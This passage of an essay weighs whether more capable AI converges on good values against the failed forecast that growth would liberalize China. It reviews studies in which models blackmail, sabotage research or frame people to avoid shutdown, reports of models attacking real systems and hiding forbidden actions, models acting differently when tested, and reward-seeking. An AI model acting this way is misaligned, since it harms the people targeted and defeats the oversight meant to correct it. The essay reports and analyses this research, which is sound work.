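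Misalignment is also often avoidable. In five of the seven runs in which insecure code caused it, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. OpenAI does not let customers stop GPT-4o's fine-tuning partway, so Schreiber and Goldstein made each training step much smaller, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 percent of the skill. Medical advice was harder, since all 12 models became misaligned before learning 90 percent of the task. In any case, the developer has to decide when to stop, because the models' intelligence did not prevent misalignment in the later steps.

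### Training on reasons and ethical advice

Developers can also make a model behave better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in models from several companies. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In tests for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

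They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Then they tried examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they used a quite different kind of example, in which a human user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

| Training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
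| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model that learned from giving advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than the models that practiced on similar dilemmas. Its improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution more closely, and without that step the rate of misbehavior was still 19 percent.

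Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Although this material looked nothing like the test, the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later training with rewards.

These experiments measured conduct, and the evidence that general ability stayed the same is indirect. Three million tokens of ethical advice is very little text for a language model and seems unlikely to make one much more intelligent. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The difference cannot come from ability, because the network was identical in both cases. Kutasov and colleagues think the unfamiliar name detaches the model from the character it learned in safety training,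 so it falls back on what its pre-training text suggests an AI would do.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten common failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods reduced all ten failures significantly and largely preserved general capability, so half an hour of training can make a model behave noticeably better without making it more capable. These methods also worked on held-out tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

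This supports the weak form of the convergence claim in one respect, because it suggests that developers who want well-behaved models can often get them. But those models are good because their developers aimed for it rather than because they are intelligent.

### How far the good training carries over

The results do not show that good values trained in one kind of situation reliably carry over to others. When Kutasov and colleagues trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test, misbehavior on the test fell, but separate audits found no matching improvement. This is worse than if the training had simply failed, because the test no longer reveals a problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not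 had that training.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that, even after training on the constitution, a model could answer differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked about its own beliefs. It had learned the content of the values better than it had adopted them, much like the ethics professor in Dung's example.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The models involved were far more capable than GPT-4o.

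The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues looked for the methods whose effects carry over best, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. The effects of bad training are just as uneven, since training on insecure code had no consistent effect on ten of the 12 open models. What a model learns from its training seems to depend on the examples, the amount of training and the model, and researchers cannot yet predict it well.

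### Consistent and inconsistent errors

So far, "good" and "bad" values have referred to how often a model does something harmful. But a model that misbehaves in 6 percent of its answers might be following a hidden goal or might just be erratic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of failure becomes more common as models grow more capable. The study measured models' performance without trying to change their values, so it is observational, unlike the other studies here.

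Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times. If it picks the same wrong answer every time, its error is consistent, which statisticians call bias. If its wrong answers are scattered, the error is inconsistent, which they call variance. The two add up to the total:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues then calculated the inconsistent share of the error:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

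A value of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and 1 means its failures follow no pattern. The inconsistent share of the error can rise even as a model improves. If a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, its total error is 0.50 and the inconsistent share is 40 percent. If a larger model has a bias² of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10, its total error is only 0.15, but the inconsistent share is 67 percent.

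Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more inconsistent its errors were. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but considerably less consistent.

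Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as size increased. On the hardest questions, the inconsistent share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues found a clearer pattern in a toy problem. They trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

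f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The bowl's lowest point is at *b*, which represents the goal, and the matrix *A* sets the bowl's shape. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

This inconsistency counts against the picture of an AI that pursues paperclips, or any other fixed goal, with perfect consistency, but it also counts against the claim that smarter AI will converge on good values. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected, so it had not settled on any answer, good or bad.

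Inconsistency may also be easier to fix than bias. Averaging several answers to the same question divides the variance by the number of answers but doesn't change the bias, which is the consistent part of the error. If bias² and variance are both 0.10, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.01, and variance's share of the error falls from 50 to 9 percent. An AI acting in the world usually can't average ten attempts, but Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help in a similar way.

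### When the rewards point at the wrong goal

All of this assumes that models are trained toward the goal people want. Hägele and colleagues warn that if they are not, greater capability could remove the other sources of error and leave a model that reliably pursues the wrong goal.

A model could learn to optimize for the grade instead of the task. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, where the model predicts what its grader rewards and adjusts its behavior to match. Such a model could appear very well behaved as long as the grader rewards good behavior.

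OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, devised an experiment to detect whether reward training strengthens a model's tendency to pursue high grades. They took versions of a model from different stages of reward training and fine-tuned each on invented documents describing the preferences of the model's grader and of some other authority, such as the user or the law. If later versions side with the grader more often, reward training has probably strengthened that tendency. Reward training also raises ability, so this design does not hold ability fixed. It tests whether the process that makes models more capable also changes whose preferences they follow.

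*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reward training, and did not find the effect. So reward training does not always produce reward-seekers, although a result from one open model is weak evidence about the leading commercial ones. Kutasov and colleagues write that training on ethical reasons, one of their own methods, would not stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if the training tasks encourage it.

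### The reply that today's models are too weak

A defender of the strong form can answer that none of these models is intelligent enough to test the claim. A superintelligence might notice that its training had taught it something vile and reject it, as a wise adult sees through bad company that a clever child might imitate. The models in these experiments also think for minutes at most, while moral insight may take years of reflection.

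The reply is logically valid, because the strong form concerns sufficiently intelligent agents, and an experiment on GPT-4o cannot refute a claim about something far more intelligent. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say they lack systematic evidence about how their methods will work on more capable models.

The available evidence does not favor the reply. If more intelligence helped models recognize and reject bad training, larger models should have resisted training on insecure code better than smaller ones, but they did worse. More reflection has mixed effects. Hägele and colleagues found that giving models a larger budget for reasoning improved their accuracy and made most of them slightly more consistent, but longer reasoning on a given question was associated with more erratic errors. In the blackmail tests, one transcript quoted by Kutasov and colleagues shows a model noting that its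 plan might count as blackmail, then going ahead because its assigned goal mattered more. After training on ethical advice, a model in the same situation also thought before acting, going through five options, but it had different priorities and accepted the shutdown.

If today's models are too weak to count as evidence against convergence, they are also too weak to count as evidence for it. A defender who makes this reply can no longer cite as evidence the finding that more capable models dislike coercive power, or the everyday impression that chatbots are becoming kinder and more sensible. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic accepts something like this. Writing as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger judged most current models "pretty well aligned" and would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human, but remained very worried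 about future systems. Claude 3 Opus came out in 2024, and more capable models existed by the time Hubinger singled it out.

Without the evidence from current models, the strong form rests on philosophical argument alone. It also no longer makes predictions that anyone can check in time. If moral insight requires more capability than any existing system has, people will learn whether the claim is true only by building an AI that may be too powerful to correct. A defender could avoid this problem by estimating how capable a model must be before it starts to resist bad training, and by predicting some sign of that resistance in models just below that level.

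## Errors of reasoning the two forecasts share, and where the comparison fails

Defenders of the convergence claim who say that today's AI models are too weak to test it make much the same mistake as the forecasters who kept postponing the date they predicted for China's liberalization. The two debates share other mistakes that are harder to notice, because each can look like ordinary learning from experience.

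### Correlation and cause

Rich countries are free more often than poor ones, and more capable models tend to rank outcomes involving coercive power lower than weaker models do. Neither pattern shows what happens when wealth or capability rises and nothing else changes. The first could arise because democracies last longer in rich countries, and the second because newer models had better training.

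The people who expected trade to liberalize China drew on evidence. The National Interest agrees with Friedberg that many of them were encouraged by the Soviet collapse, and notes Friedberg's point that academic studies appeared to give their theory a "sound empirical footing". But policymakers could not use a comparison between countries to predict how much freer China itself would become as it grew.

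### Related cases counted as independent

In 1998, Rowen's rule had a perfect record, since none of the 31 countries above the income threshold was Not Free. How much that record proves depends on how far the countries influenced one another. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as a set of related ones. A standard formula for it is:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

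Here *n* is the number of cases and *r* is the average correlation between any two of them. When *r* is 0, every case counts in full, and when *r* is 1, all the cases together count as one.

If *r* is 0.2, the 31 countries count as 31 ÷ 7, or about 4.4 independent cases. Let *p* be the true share of such countries that would be Not Free. The chance of seeing no exceptions among *n* independent countries is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. If we rule out values of *p* that give a perfect record less than a 5 percent chance, *p* could be as high as 9 percent with 31 independent countries, but as high as 49 percent with 4.4. So if *r* is 0.2, a perfect record is compatible with nearly half of all rich countries being exceptions.

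The same formula applies to AI models. If *r* is 0.5, the 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested count as about 1.9.

| Correlation between cases (r) | What 31 countries count as | Highest exception rate a perfect record allows | What 23 models count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 9% | 23 |
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 21% | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 49% | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 79% | 1.9 |

These values of *r* are illustrative, and applying the bound to a fractional number of cases is an approximation. For countries, *r* should exclude any similarity that income produces, because that is the effect the theory predicts. Still, the table shows that even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective number of cases. Adding more cases helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is five at a correlation of 0.2.

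There is good evidence that countries are far from independent of one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out that several tribes might share a custom because they had all taken it from one source. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, looked at 100 highly cited studies that compare countries. Only 42 percent of those on economic development and 8 percent of those on cultural values included any attempt to deal with the problem.

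Claessens and colleagues then simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other, but nearby nations tended to have similar values of both. An ordinary regression should find a false relationship about 5 percent of the time. When neighbors were strongly similar, it did so up to 77 percent of the time, and controlling for latitude still left the rate above 50 percent. When they reanalyzed 12 published correlations with better controls, half were compatible with no relationship. Their work measures how much of the variation between nations comes from location and ancestry, so it doesn't supply a value of *r* for the formula.

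Nations' levels of democracy are also not independent of one another. *Shared cultural ancestry predicts the global diffusion of democracy* (Kyritsis, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) covers 221 modern and historical nations and uses three measures, including the Freedom House ratings that Rowen relied on. Over the past fifty years, nations whose languages or religions share ancestors have had similar levels of democracy. Linguistic ancestry explained up to 12 percent of the differences between pairs of nations, and religious ancestry up to 17 percent, compared with about 1 percent for geographic distance. For most of that period, the level of democracy among a country's linguistic relatives also helped to predict its own level ten years later. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, for example, all inherited parts of the British political system, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence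 that wealth makes a country free.

### Correlated errors in language models

Researchers have measured *r* directly in AI models, though for factual judgements and not for values. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven model families to make judgements such as whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. At the same correlation, 23 models would be worth 2.4 votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that 32 models supply only about 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on similar tasks.

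A believer in convergence could reasonably reply that capable models might agree because they are all approaching the truth, just as good mathematicians give the same answers because the answers are right. To rule out this kind of agreement, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking at random. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, shared more than 99 percent of their wrong answers.

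More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If models agree more as they become more capable, that is therefore poor evidence that they are converging on the truth, because they also converge on some of the same mistakes. Polling more models does not correct those mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 91 percent.

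Moral questions are harder to check than legal ones because no agreed answer key exists. Kim and colleagues could set the correct answers aside and study the rest. Doing the same with the models' preferences about poverty or power would require first deciding which preferences are correct, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

### Forecasts without a mechanism

Rowen admitted that no strong theory explained the link between income and freedom. Many people who expect AI to become kinder as it becomes more capable also point to a trend without explaining what produces it. Such a forecast can still come true, but nobody can tell when the trend should stop without knowing its cause.

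One participant in an online discussion about aligning AI with morality applied this point to both forecasts. On this view, liberal government spread because human work and ideas had become too valuable to waste, not because rulers became more benevolent. Governments that let people develop and use their talents gained a small advantage that grew over time. That advantage need not last. In China, censorship and surveillance technology let the state have growth without giving the public much power. If liberal government depended on the state's need for productive citizens, it may disappear once the state no longer needs them.

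People have argued for years that the trend toward democracy could reverse. It is only two centuries old, and nearly all states were dictatorships for most of the five thousand years that states have existed. In the best-known economic account, landowning elites feared democracy because voters could divide up their land. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide and they could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also had more to lose from strikes and unrest. Automation could undo both of these reasons to accept democracy. Workers whose labor nobody needs cannot gain much by striking, and people who live on welfare payments have more reason to demand redistribution.

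Von Knebel reviewed the scholarly literature behind this argument and found three main reasons elites shared power. Growth reduced inequality, so voters had less reason to demand heavy redistribution. Governments needed large armies, and many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars, partly in return for military service and higher taxes. Employers needed educated workers. Automation threatens to weaken all three. It might also help autocrats process enough information to run an economy well, which the Soviet Union's planners could never do.

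The history only partly supports the argument. Von Knebel finds little support for the popular idea that armed citizens frightened rulers into democracy. An individual factory owner also had little reason to support mass schooling, since its benefits took decades to arrive and went mostly to other people. Modern democracy is so young that researchers have few cases to study, and many causes changed at once. But the argument would matter even if it were only partly right. Someone could accept that development favored democracy in the past and still predict that much richer, automated societies will be less free.

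AI models may likewise be honest and considerate today because customers want such models and developers reward that behavior. Those pressures work only as long as people can choose between models and retrain the ones they dislike. If good conduct depends on them, a trend observed while humans are in charge gives no assurance that systems will behave well once they no longer need human approval. The trend could continue if good conduct comes from intelligence itself, but a chart of capability against behavior would look the same under either explanation.

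### Seeing the good and adapting to pressure

Both forecasts tend to assume that an agent that can see what is good will want it. China's leaders understood the case for democracy, but, as Persuasion's *Why China Didn't Liberalize* puts it, the Party's interests "plainly did not lie in democratization", which would have threatened its monopoly on power. The AI forecast treats a model's skill at answering ethical questions as a sign that it will act on the answers. But the model in the blackmail test recognized that its plan might be blackmail and carried it out anyway.

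Forethought points out that most governments that are not democracies now pretend to be, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. This suggests that rulers across most of the world can understand what others approve of well enough to imitate it, without wanting it themselves. Counting constitutions and elections would show a strong convergence on democracy, but much of it would be imitation.

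Another shared error is to forget that the subject of the forecast can adapt. China's rulers adapted to the pressure from growth, and models change their behavior when they recognize a test.

However, people who pretend to hold a value can come to hold it. In the nineteenth century, the US government put intense pressure on the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, which the Church regarded as a defining practice. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against plural marriage. Forethought calls the timing convenient, but most Mormons today do disapprove of polygamy. Optimists can fairly point out that a model that starts by producing approved answers for reward might also come to hold the values behind them. But the Mormons' change took generations and the pressure came first, so their values changed because of outside effort rather than growing wisdom.

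### Modern values as the natural end point

In the 1990s, many Western observers assumed that history was moving toward the kind of society they lived in. Forethought warns that history has trivially moved toward people's values, because those values come from whatever processes produced the modern world. Someone living in a world that had become steadily more authoritarian could also look back, approve of each step and call it progress.

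The essay describes three ways in which values could have become more liberal without getting closer to the truth. The trend might be an accident of history, and modern values could have been far more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values might suit the economic conditions of industrial and post-industrial societies, and advanced AI could end those conditions. Or countries might have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect further moral progress.

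Progress can also look steadier than it was because people notice the improvements they already value. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 humans were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals in factory farms each year. Anyone who thinks animal suffering matters a great deal may conclude that the twentieth century made the world worse overall. Oppressed people won many of their rights by protesting and going on strike, which animals can't do and digital minds couldn't do if their designers built them never to complain.

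In the AI debate, people make this error when they call a model's values good because those values resemble their own. Most of the text that models learn from was written in the same period that shaped their developers and users, so some resemblance is almost guaranteed. If engineers in 1700 had trained a model on the writing of their time, it would probably have accepted slavery, and a more capable version might have defended slavery more eloquently. Many of those engineers would have thought the model's values were good.

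### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference between the two cases is that developers train models toward values they have chosen, while American officials could only hope that trade would affect the Communist Party. According to The Japan Times (2019), Johnston argues that no attempt to liberalize China failed, because nobody had made a meaningful one. If that is right, China was a fairly pure test of whether liberal government would come as a by-product of growth. That makes it relevant to the convergence claim, which expects good values as a by-product of intelligence, but a poor guide to what AI developers can achieve by trying.

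The occupation of West Germany and Japan after 1945 is a closer historical parallel to training, because the victors set out to change how both countries were governed. Both became democracies and have remained so. Deliberate training therefore supports optimism about AI, though not the claim that greater intelligence itself leads to good values. The parallel is reassuring only if developers choose good values, since training works for whatever values they choose.

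Models also learn from human writing, which favors optimists too, for the reasons Heylighen gave. But that writing records bad conduct as well as good. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that blackmail is an extreme case on a continuum with normal social behavior, such as market prices, the exercise of authority and take-it-or-leave-it offers. In their view, people are surprised when a model blackmails someone because they expect intelligence to reproduce only behavior that society approves of, while the model has learned from everything people do. They also think human morality varies too much between contexts and periods for the idea of a universally moral AI to be clear.

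The two forecasts also differ in that researchers can test AI models in experiments like those on insecure code, while nobody can rerun the past thirty years with China outside the WTO. Johnston notes that the case against engagement relies on a mostly unstated claim about what would have happened under another policy. Experiments favor neither side of the AI debate in advance, but they leave both with less excuse for relying on correlations. The experiments have limits, because copies of one model are closely related cases, and nobody could safely repeat a test on a system too powerful to correct.

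China's rulers also had interests to defend before growth began. The Party had held power for half a century when China joined the WTO, and its leaders stood to lose their positions and perhaps their freedom. A neural network has no career or privileges to protect before training. This again favors optimists, because developers do not have to overcome an established opponent. But the advantage may shrink during training, as the model acquires values that it could act to preserve. The more capable models that Mazeika and colleagues tested accepted changes to their preferences less readily. Developers may therefore find it easier to correct a model's values early.

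One difference between the two forecasts clearly favors the sceptics. Economic growth gives money, education and contacts to millions of citizens, many of whom would like more say in how their country is run. Modernization theorists could therefore point to a group with a motive to demand freedom and growing means to do so. An AI system need not contain anything similar. Greater capability makes the system better at pursuing whatever goals it has, but does not by itself strengthen any part of it that favors better goals. If growth failed to liberalize China even with such a group, people who predict that smarter AI will have good values need to explain what would take the group's place.

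### Mistakes that sceptics make

China is only one country, though sceptics often treat it as settling the matter. How much its failure to liberalize should count depends on the strength of the claim being tested. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, one on which 90 percent of rich dictatorships liberalize within a generation and one on which only 30 percent do. After a single failure, the probability of the first theory falls from 50 to about 13 percent. If that theory had predicted 60 percent instead, its probability would fall only to about 36 percent. China is therefore strong evidence against the claim that rich dictatorships almost always liberalize, but only modest evidence against the claim that they tend to. South Korea, Taiwan and Spain should also be counted, since they did liberalize after growing richer.

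The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Grok's praise of Hitler shows that a capable model can behave terribly, but not how often capable models do. The experiments on insecure code also involve related cases, and their results varied widely between models. A sceptic who discounts the agreement among models because they have so much in common must also discount their shared failures. The orthogonality thesis can't establish how common bad values are, since it shows only that they are possible.

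Hindsight also makes the forecasters look more foolish than they were. Thomas warns against accounts of engagement that "cherry-pick the words proved most wrong by time". Readers who know the outcome will remember Clinton's joke about nailing Jell-O to the wall and forget the many careful statements around it. They may also assume that the failure was obvious from the start, although democracy had followed growth in South Korea and Taiwan little more than a decade before.

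Years before engagement fell out of favor in Washington, James Mann asked what would happen if China became richer and more powerful but remained a one-party state that repressed organized dissent. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) quotes the question and notes that this was one of three scenarios Mann considered. Mann deserves credit for taking the possibility seriously when many officials did not, but he didn't forecast it. Ben Friedman's 2010 prediction that China would grow without becoming much freer over the next ten years is better evidence of foresight, because events could have proved it wrong.

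## Evidence that would tell convergence from orthogonality

Friedman's forecast was informative because supporters of engagement expected something different. Likewise, an observation about AI can help settle the dispute only if the two sides expect different results. Much of the everyday evidence about chatbots doesn't help, because both sides expect the same results.

### What each side predicts

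The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so it predicts very little. The strong convergence claim is also hard to test, because its defenders can reply that any badly behaved model was not intelligent enough.

The weak form is easier to test. Its defenders expect growing capability to improve a model's values. Sceptics expect a model to keep whatever values its training gave it and to get better at acting on them.

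Both sides expect a capable model trained on modern text to condemn slavery, because nearly all modern authors do. Suppose someone gives the convergence claim a 20 percent chance of being true. They think such a model would condemn slavery with probability 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.95 if values simply follow training. After seeing the model condemn slavery, their belief in convergence should be:

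(0.2 × 0.99) ÷ (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.207

If a modern model rejects slavery, belief in convergence rises from 20 percent to about 21 percent. Asking ten more modern models would add little, because they learned from much the same text. Only a surprising answer, such as a defense of slavery, would change the belief much, lowering it to about 5 percent.

Suppose a model learned from writers who mostly accepted slavery, and that it would condemn slavery with probability 0.6 if convergence is true and 0.1 otherwise. If it condemns slavery, the probability of convergence rises from 20 to 60 percent, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 10 percent. These figures are invented to illustrate why the choice of training text matters so much.

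Four kinds of experiment could separate the two sides in this way.

| Experiment | Result if capability improves values | Result if values follow training |
|---|---|---|
| Train models on different moral sources | Their moral differences shrink as capability grows | The differences persist or become sharper |
| Train models on text from before a moral change | More capable models reject more of the period's prejudices | More capable models express the same prejudices more fluently |
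| Try to instil bad values in models of different sizes | Bad values become harder to instil than harmless ones | Bad values are no harder to instil at any size |
| Make good conduct costly | Conduct moves closer to what the model says is right | The gap remains, and conduct follows rewards |

### Training on different moral sources

Most of what the first experiment needs already exists. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. They trained similar pairs with different amounts of computation and compared their language skills, numeracy, knowledge and programming. They did not report how the models in each pair compare on moral questions, but anyone with access to the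 models could ask them the same questions and count how often their answers differ.

The comparison should match the models by ability, because training them with equal computation does not make them equally able. The older text puts talkie at a disadvantage. Some test questions assume knowledge that postdates this text, and leaving them out roughly halves the gap between talkie and its twin. Text scanned from print also contains many transcription errors. In controlled experiments, models trained on old text transcribed by conventional scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70 percent.

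Models could also seem to converge only because their answers become less random, as might have happened in *Utility Engineering*. If two models really differ on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions but each answers at random half the time, they would disagree on about 42. Asking each question many times would show how much of the disagreement comes from this randomness.

If the differences shrank after this correction, it would matter which views the models converged on. Both might move toward modern opinion, or toward views that few people have held in either period. Models in other languages would make the result more convincing, since English-language authors influenced one another. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a historical cut-off date.

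### Training on text from before a moral change

*ProgressGym* (2024) was an early attempt to study moral progress with dated historical texts. Researchers have since trained several models from scratch on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares one such model, TypewriterLM, with others on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing would score about 25 percent.

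| Model | Dates of training text | Weights (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 | 34% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 43% |
| talkie-1930 | up to 1930 | 13 | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | up to 2025 | 4 | 77% |

None of these historical models is suitable for the slavery question, because all of them learned from text written after Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s. They are better suited to later shifts, such as changing attitudes to interracial marriage or to married women working.

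The closest thing to a result comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), in which talkie and GPT-5.5 completed 12 sentences on contested moral subjects. The two models took opposite sides on 10 of them. For example, talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful" and described hitting a misbehaving child as justifiable.

This is what sceptics would expect, but Yakura and colleagues were studying whether talking to such a model changes people's beliefs about moral decline. They deliberately chose contested subjects, and drew four of the 12 from survey questions on which public opinion had shifted greatly. GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side, so they made it choose. GPT-5.5 is also far more capable than talkie, so a believer in convergence could credit its more modern views to its intelligence. Comparing talkie with its modern twin would rule out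 that explanation.

The choice of questions also matters. Many thoughtful people today disagree about the death penalty and abortion, two of the 12 subjects, so a difference between the models on those subjects does not show which has better values. Interracial marriage is a better test because few people on either side of the AI debate would defend the older opposition to it.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) offers a small comparison by size of Polish models trained only on text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million weights produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A model with 349 million weights wrote in the style of a demographic study and made up the statistics. The larger model's prejudice was more sophisticated but no weaker. However, this is one sample from each of two tiny models,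 and the prompt raised the subject. Given a neutral opening for a news item, the larger model produced a birth notice.

### Dissenters, leaks and modern feedback

Old text includes the writing of abolitionists, who published for decades before they won, so a model that condemns slavery may only be repeating them. Suppose this raises the probability that a model would condemn slavery without convergence from 0.1 to 0.4. Seeing it do so would then raise a 20 percent belief in convergence to only 27 percent, compared with 60 percent when that probability was 0.1.

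Researchers could remove abolitionist writing from the training data. They should keep general arguments about liberty and suffering, because defenders of convergence expect a capable model to reason from those to the wrongness of slavery. Alternatively, researchers could leave the abolitionist writing in and estimate how common its view is in the data. If models condemned slavery more often than the data did, and the difference grew with capability, that would favor convergence.

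Later text can also leak into training. Despite filtering, talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Its makers also used modern Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behavior in ways that don't belong to its period. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building their model's training answers almost entirely from words in documents written before 1913.

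A cut-off date can also mislead about a model's period. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* puts the median date of talkie's training text at around 1860, so the model's views may reflect the nineteenth century more than its cut-off year, 1930. A series of models with different cut-offs would help to show how much values change when only the training text changes. Luo and colleagues mention one such series, Ranke-4B, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946.

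Asking a modern model to play a person from the past is a poor substitute for training a model on period text, though it would be much cheaper. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that giving a modern model examples of period prose did not get it to write in a consistent period style. Fine-tuning produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively conclude that a model may have to learn from period text from the start.

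The hardest limitation to overcome is talkie's low ability. On ARC-Easy, it scores well below a modern model with less than a third as many weights, so defenders of convergence can argue that it is too weak to reason beyond its sources. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough historical text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a much better test, though it would still be far less capable than today's best models.

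### Whether bad values become harder to instil

The closest existing evidence is Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that training on insecure code tended to do more damage to larger models. This counts against convergence but is not conclusive, because larger models may learn everything faster.

A better experiment would compare how many examples models need to learn a bad value and a harmless one. Suppose a small model needs 1,000 examples to acquire either contempt for foreigners or an enthusiasm for railways, while a larger model needs 400 for the contempt and 200 for the enthusiasm. The larger model learns contempt from fewer examples than the small one does, but it needs twice as many for contempt as for enthusiasm. If that ratio kept rising with capability, it would be a sign of the resistance that defenders of convergence predict, while a flat ratio would favor the sceptics.

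Safety training would distort the result because it is meant to make bad values harder to instil, so the experiment should use base models. Even in these, a value may be harder to instil simply because it was rare in their training text.

Models trained on historical text could show whether models resist values because they are bad or because they are unfamiliar. In a model trained on text from 1900, racial hierarchy is familiar and racial equality is not. If intelligence favors good values, then the larger such a model is, the more easily it should accept equality compared with an equally unfamiliar but harmless idea. If familiarity explains the resistance, equality should have no such advantage.

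### Conduct when acting well is costly

Doing the right thing can mean that a model fails a task, gets a lower grade or is shut down. Researchers can ask a model what would be right in such a situation, then put the same model in it and see whether it does what it said. If intelligence makes models good, more capable models should do what they said more often, and larger penalties should not make them do so less.

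Even when acting well requires no sacrifice, the advice models give is a poor match for the values they say it should encourage. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, gave four models everyday dilemmas and asked which of Schwartz's ten values they should encourage when advising the person. The models then wrote the advice, and another model judged which values it encouraged. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.50, compared with about 0.30 for random answers. Reasoning step by step before giving the advice lowered the match in three of the four models. Some of the gap may be measurement error, since the judging model did not always agree with human raters.

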